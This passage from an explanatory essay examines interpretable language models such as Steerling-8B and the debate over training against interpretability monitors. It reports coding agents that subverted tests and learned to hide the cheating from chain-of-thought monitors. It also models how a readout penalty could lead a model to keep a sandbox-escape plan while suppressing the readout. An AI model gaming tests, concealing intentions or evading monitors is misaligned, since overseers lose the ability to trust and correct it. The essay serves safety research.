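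Madsen and colleagues do not measure such leakage into the known concepts, but the module leaves plenty of room for it. The module passes on up to 32 known concepts at each position, while the labels mark only about four to eight for a whole chunk, so most of the concepts passed on are probably not among those labeled. Their activations may be tiny, but later calculations could still use them. The exact activations of the correct concepts could also carry extra information.

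### Separation between known and unknown concepts

The independence loss removes only linear relationships between known and unknown concepts. Like the covariance penalties for side channels, it could miss an unknown concept that encoded the exclusive or of two known ones. Madsen and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that token scores are linear in the known and unknown parts. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the two contributions to a score uncorrelated, but the unknown concepts can still carry information about the known ones.

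The loss also measures covariance rather than correlation, so it falls if the vectors become shorter. Halving the length of both parts would divide the loss by 16 without separating them any better. Comparisons of the loss between models or stages of training are therefore hard to interpret.

Madsen and colleagues report that all four of their interpretability measures improved with compute, and that the independence loss at full size was better than predicted. That prediction used only total compute, and gave 2.16 against a measured 1.55. A more detailed fit, based on both model size and the amount of training data, matched the smaller models' results more closely. It predicted 0.62, so the measured loss was about two and a half times the predicted value. The other measures came closer to their predictions, but the separation between named and unnamed concepts is still hard to forecast.

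### Steering

To test whether concepts control the output, Madsen and colleagues added a chosen concept's vector to the hidden states in the later layers and had the model write 128 tokens. A language model scored the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. The results cover 72 randomly chosen concepts.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
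| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse text. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors. Madsen and colleagues say this happened because the model had not encountered such changes in training. This violated their own validity condition, and they discovered it only after pretraining.

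Mid-training therefore included four short phases that trained the model to respond when the researchers added a concept's vector. One loss rewarded the model for activating the concept, and another for predicting words associated with it. This made the concepts more useful as controls, but it also makes the steering results weaker evidence about ordinary behaviour, because a model trained to respond to an added vector may not rely on the same concept when nobody adds it.

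Removing a concept requires more care because its vector raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others, so subtracting it can promote unrelated words. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the model favoured words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They now lower only the scores that the concept raises. This works for steering, but the example shows that a concept's vector can affect the output in ways its name does not suggest.

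*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes adding, removing and combining concepts as the model generates text. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies similar methods to prompts about weapons, self-harm and other harmful subjects. Steerling's base model gave harmful answers to 80% of these prompts. Suppressing the relevant concepts and copying in the concept activations from a refusal reduced this to 29%, a larger effect than fine-tuning a LLaMA-8B model on 10,000 examples.

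That is a substantial reduction for a method that needs no retraining, but copying the activations of "I cannot help with that" is close to imposing a refusal. The results cover only harmful categories, so they do not measure how often the method would block harmless requests. Someone also has to recognise which prompts need it. Guide Labs acknowledges it has only begun to stress-test the approach.

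### After instruction tuning

Madsen and colleagues finally fine-tuned Steerling on examples of instructions and answers, keeping the original losses but not the steering ones.

| Stage | Concept loss | Independence loss | Concept contribution | Known concept alignment (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.002 | 1.91 | 0.851 | 3.73 |
| Mid-trained | 0.002 | 1.55 | 0.876 | 3.77 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.002 | 2.86 | 0.893 | 3.81 |

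During fine-tuning, concept contribution and alignment reached their best values, but the independence loss nearly doubled. Madsen and colleagues take this to mean that the known and unknown concepts overlap more. They suggest that answers may differ from the surrounding text in ways that make their concepts harder to predict, but they have not tested this. The separation worsened even though the fine-tuning included a penalty meant to preserve it, so a representation prescribed once may not stay reliable after further training.

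The tuned model also fell further behind its competitors. It averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five tuned models of similar size averaged 45.4%. LLaDA, whose training procedure Guide Labs largely followed at this stage, reached 54.7%. Guide Labs has not yet tried further training with reinforcement learning, which many current models receive and which would put more pressure on the concepts.

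Almost all the evidence about Steerling comes from the company that built it. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes an outside trial on a small Nvidia computer, but it was a demonstration, not a systematic test. *Steerling-8B*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the named concepts affecting its decisions. The module's structure partly addresses this concern, because an active concept changes the token scores by a known amount. But if the unknown concepts and the residual were enough to determine most predictions, the named concepts could be accurate and still have little effect.

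## Does training for readability destroy it?

Most prescribed representations depend on training a network's hidden states to meet a target. Steerling-8B, for example, learned its named concepts from a loss on its internal variables. A common view in AI safety is that developers should never train on anything that reads a model's internals, because the model will learn to produce reassuring readings. If that were true of all such training, prescribing a readable code would make the code unreliable for oversight.

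### The objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the warning in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

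Even simply discarding the models that a detector flags can make bad models rarer and the detector less useful. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, of which 60 are sound, 30 have a bad goal that the detector can see, and 10 have a bad goal that it can't. Discarding the flagged models reduces the share of bad models from 40% to 14%. But the detector can't catch any of the 10 bad models that remain, so it is useless for judging the 70 survivors. Training repeats this kind of selection many thousands of times, and can also create new bad goals that the detector can't see.

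Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the warning into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). A model produces an output X by a method M, and people analyse M with a technique T. He writes that developers should train only on X, "Never [M], never [T]", because T is how they find out that the model is misbehaving.

The evidence behind the rule concerned written reasoning rather than hidden states. OpenAI's *Chain of Thought Monitoring* (2025) reported on models that cheated at coding tasks, for instance by subverting the tests, and often said so in their chains of thought. According to Mowshowitz, when the reward included a monitor of that reasoning, the agent at first became more capable without cheating more. With further training, it still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed this. OpenAI therefore advised against strong optimization pressure on the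 reasoning of frontier models.

Mowshowitz adds that avoiding an explicit penalty is not enough. If developers repair a training environment whenever the monitor exposes a way to cheat, only the cheats that the monitor misses remain for the model to learn. OpenAI's researchers raised the same possibility but had found no evidence of it. Almost any use of a monitor creates some pressure of this kind, so an absolute ban is hard to follow. Mowshowitz's own advice to use the pressure "wisely" suggests limiting it more than banning it.

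### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to control what a model learns from each piece of data. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by its co-founder Thomas McGrath, gives the example of arithmetic texts written in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate, and developers ordinarily can't get one effect without the other.

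The first step splits the training signal into labelled parts. The gradient at a hidden state shows how small changes there would affect the loss. For each feature in a sparse autoencoder, the researchers take the dot product of the feature's vector with the gradient, multiply it by the feature's activation, and average over the text. This estimates how strongly the text acts on each feature, including "pirate speech", arithmetic, and features nobody would have thought of, such as transitional phrases that begin with "So". An algorithm could then keep the arithmetic part of the signal and drop the rest. Eventually, a language model with a written constitution might make this choice for every example.

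Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns another way to express the same thing. Goodfire therefore tries to change what the model learns from the data instead of blocking something the data still reinforces, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop". (Backpropagation is the procedure that calculates the gradient.) One of the methods that inspired this work is gradient routing, which limits which parts of a network a given training signal can change.

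Goodfire's main evidence comes from reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Goodfire trained probes to find factual claims in a model's answers, classify them as true or false, and detect whether the model had successfully corrected or withdrawn the false ones. It used the output of this last step as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. According to *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026), a review by a member of the research group Aether, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate when run with its probes.

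Goodfire acknowledges that models trained against monitors of their hidden states have sometimes learned to defeat those monitors. To guard against this, it ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model as that copy read text written by the model in training. Changes in the trained model's internal representations could then affect the reward only through the text. The probes still detected hallucinations in the trained model after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

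This is a good result, but hallucination may be a favourable case. The Aether review notes that a model can easily learn the honest behaviour, which is to state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise. An overseer would worry more about tasks on which the honest approach earns much less reward.

The critics' best argument is about how to check a model after training. One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still examine its causes, first in the written reasoning and then in the hidden states. If the developer trains on the hidden states and the bad behaviour stops, there is nothing further upstream to examine, and the model may simply have become harder to read.

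The same commenter expects AI companies to adopt any method that seems to work unless someone first proves that it makes models harder to read, and thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Another critic objects less to the research than to the prospect of Goodfire selling such methods to frontier developers.

Goodfire proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools have to use little compute because they run at every step, while a test before release can use slow and thorough methods, such as AI agents that investigate the model. McGrath calls this hypothetical for now. He says its main limit is that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, so they might all fail on a model that stopped fitting that assumption.

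### The case for research

Those critics were responding to a post by Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda (2026) doesn't know whether training on hidden states would make frontier models safer, and argues that this is a reason to find out. Some goals may be much easier to specify in terms of a model's hidden states than its behavior. For example, hidden states might reveal whether a model behaved well only because it thought someone was watching.

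He also thinks the objection unfairly singles out one kind of training. All training optimizes an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Training on behaviour is standard practice, even though it can also teach a model to look good. Whether hidden states are more fragile than behaviour is an empirical question.

How fragile they are probably depends on the method. A developer can add a probe's score to the loss and calculate the gradient through the probe, which tells training how to change each number in the hidden state to lower the score. In most reinforcement learning for language models, by contrast, the update is proportional to

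(reward − average reward) × gradient of log p(text)

A probe's output can change the reward, but the gradient is computed only through the probability of the text, not through the probe. The Aether review calls this indirect pressure. This pressure is weaker because training never calculates which hidden state would satisfy the probe, but the review does not consider it safe by default. The agents in OpenAI's experiment learned to hide their intentions under the same kind of pressure.

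Nanda worries more about training against probes that developers keep retraining to match the changing model. Training against a frozen probe may leave the information readable by a new one, but if developers keep updating the probe, the model could eventually become unreadable to any probe of that kind.

His most useful argument is that how robust a monitor must be depends on the model's alternatives to evading it. Training usually finds the easiest way to lower the loss. A monitor therefore has to be extremely robust if evading it is the only way to do a task well, but if an honest solution is nearly as good, evading the monitor only has to be harder than switching to that solution. This argument fits both sets of results so far, since honesty about facts was easy to learn and cheating was the best way to score on some of OpenAI's coding tasks.

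Nanda replies to the worry about checking that interpretability consists of several tools, and some may keep working when others break. Nonlinear probes might still work when linear ones fail, and a probe for one concept might still work when training puts pressure on another. He also doubts there is much to lose yet, since he does not trust any existing lie detector. Chains of thought were easier to defend because people could already read and use them.

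His comparison of probes to reward models is weaker. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are often a linear readout on a network's last hidden state, so in a sense developers have trained against probes for years. But that network is normally separate from the model being trained, so a reward model is more like Goodfire's frozen copy than a probe on the model itself.

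*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) predicts that training on interpretability will be the most promising way to align these systems, but calls it dangerous territory. The main reason the post gives for distrusting current methods is that they work by defining good outputs.

### Byrnes's open loop

Steven Byrnes accepts the objection for language models but defends a different design. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he calls Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's argument "100% right" but points to human compassion as an apparent exception. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular activity inside a learned model of the world, and so acts as a kind of interpretability tool in the training loop.

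His explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them by different rules. In a simplified version, a thought or plan is a vector b, and its appeal is a weighted sum w·b. Prediction errors change the system that produces b, while rewards change only w. A detector can then read b and influence the reward without creating a gradient that changes how b represents things. In a language model, however, the same weights hold both knowledge and tendencies to act, so a reward can change everything the detector reads.

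Byrnes soon added a correction. If the system already has a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the detector, and happens to try it, reward will make that plan more common. The separation stops reward from directly building such plans but not from selecting them. He thinks the approach is worth studying but may not be viable at all.

Concept bottlenecks offer a small test of the idea because training them sequentially also stops the task loss from changing how the model represents concepts. In Mahinpei and colleagues' parity test, the label predictor still exploited information in the soft concept scores, much as in Byrnes's correction.

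A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests using gradient routing to apply rewards only to the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters, or how to create them without a large loss of performance.

### Three pressures on a readable code

Much of this disagreement comes from treating all training on hidden states alike. For a model with a prescribed representation, the loss can have three parts:

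total loss = task loss + λ × format loss + μ × readout penalty

The task loss rewards any information that improves the output, whether or not people can read the channel that carries it. This pressure alone can explain why superposed features passed through small activations in the SoLU models, and why side channels learned to carry information that the concepts already supplied. Training did not penalise those networks for what a readout revealed. Training only on X, as Mowshowitz recommends, does not reduce this pressure.

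The format loss rewards hidden states that resemble the prescribed code. For example, a concept variable should match its label, or a vector should lie close to the right sum of symbols. When the labels are correct, this discourages hiding, because the loss rises if a variable omits something that is present. However, the loss measures only resemblance, so a network can satisfy it without using the code correctly. Vankov and Bowers's network often produced a correct description of a sentence and then recalled the wrong word.

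The readout penalty raises the training loss when the readout shows something unwelcome, such as a plan to escape a sandbox. Training can lower the loss by removing the plan or by changing the readout so that it no longer shows the plan. Yudkowsky warned about this pressure.

The format loss and the readout penalty can push the same variable in opposite directions. Suppose a variable ĉ, between 0 and 1, should be 1 whenever the model has such a plan. With λ = 1, the format loss in those cases is −ln ĉ and the penalty is μĉ. If the model keeps the plan and μ is above 1, the sum of the two terms is lowest at ĉ = 1/μ, where it equals 1 + ln μ.

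| Penalty μ | Cost of an accurate readout (ĉ = 1) | Lowest cost with the plan kept | Readout at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.39 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.61 | 0.01 |

If giving up the plan would raise the task loss by 3, a penalty of 4 leaves the plan in place and reduces the readout to 0.25. With a penalty of 20, giving up the plan produces a lower total loss than keeping it. If developers stop using labels before they add the penalty, λ is zero. Moving the readout to zero then adds no loss, so no penalty, however large, favors removing the plan.

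The example assumes that training finds the lowest loss, that it can move the readout freely, and that the labels correctly identify the plan. Getting such labels is the hardest part in practice, since an overseer who had perfect ones would have little need for the readout. Still, the example shows why the same variable can become more readable under one loss and less readable under another. It also quantifies Nanda's point about alternatives, because the outcome depends on how much the honest solution adds to the loss.

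Every prescribed representation described here is trained with the task loss, and most also use a format loss, but few use a penalty on what the readout reveals. Taken literally, Mowshowitz's rule would forbid the format loss too, since it trains on M, but his reason for the rule only partly applies to it. Once developers have trained a variable to match a set of labels, its agreement with those labels is no longer independent evidence. This is a reason to test the variable on new labels, but it isn't a sign that the variable has become deceptive.

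The clearest exception is the penalty that some designs apply to the side channel, such as the adversary in Sun and colleagues' generators. This penalty optimizes against a detector in Yudkowsky's sense, even though its purpose is to make the model easier to read. When Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial training, they found the weakness he predicts, since a new classifier could still detect information that the adversary missed.

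### When a fixed architecture helps

A probe is easy to evade because the rest of the network does not depend on it. Its score can fall while later layers still use the same information in another form. If the prescribed variables are the only path to the output, removing information from them to hide it from the overseer also keeps later layers from using it. Concealment then makes the network's task harder, an effect that no monitor attached from outside can produce.

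The protection is weaker if later layers train together with the code, because they can learn to use the variables in ways their names do not suggest. It is strongest when something outside the network's control fixes how later stages read the variables. In the puzzle solver of Hersche and colleagues, designers wrote the reasoning rules in advance, so the image network had to produce codes those rules could process.

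A comment on Byrnes's post describes a similar case in language models, a system that learns by rewriting its own prompt while its weights stay fixed. The prompt has to work as instructions to an unchanged model, which favours clear text. People read it only after training ends, so their objections have not influenced the wording. The task loss therefore rewards readability, provided that people understand the text as well as the model does. Current designs for hidden states in large language models have no comparable incentive for readability. Steerling's concept module comes after 32 unconstrained layers, and information can also reach the output through its unknown concepts and residual.

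Even when a network can only reach its output through the prescribed variables, developers need to check regularly what those variables mean. Goodfire describes drift in these meanings during training as perhaps the most challenging problem for its approach. A fixed architecture does not prevent drift, because the network can learn to put different information in the same layer. Developers can test for this by collecting new examples, labelling them independently of the training labels, and comparing the new labels with the readout.

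Such tests need many positive examples. If a readout catches the concept in all of n fresh examples that contain it, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 examples. Finding 300 real examples is easy for Mediterranean cuisine but very hard for concealed plans. Staged examples are easier to produce, but success on them may not carry over to real ones.

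The reward also has to exclude the readout used for checking. The Aether review adds the stricter condition that developers hold back some measures that are uncorrelated with anything they train on. Two probes can share blind spots, or both lose accuracy when training puts pressure on one of them. According to the review, researchers are still working out how to measure such correlations.

If a model has a prescribed representation, a score from its named concepts should therefore not serve as both the reward and the final test. Developers who reward or penalise those concepts could hold out probes for testing the parts the names do not cover, such as Steerling's unknown concepts and residual. They could also calculate the reward on a frozen copy of the model, as Goodfire did, which would stop the trained model from earning reward by changing the meaning of its own variables.

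Excluding a readout from the reward protects it from one source of pressure but does not make it complete. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its chain of thought without being trained to do so. A model could likewise leave its deception out of a prescribed code if it has an open side channel. Guide Labs has not yet trained Steerling with reinforcement learning, so the company can still decide which of the model's readouts to reserve for testing.
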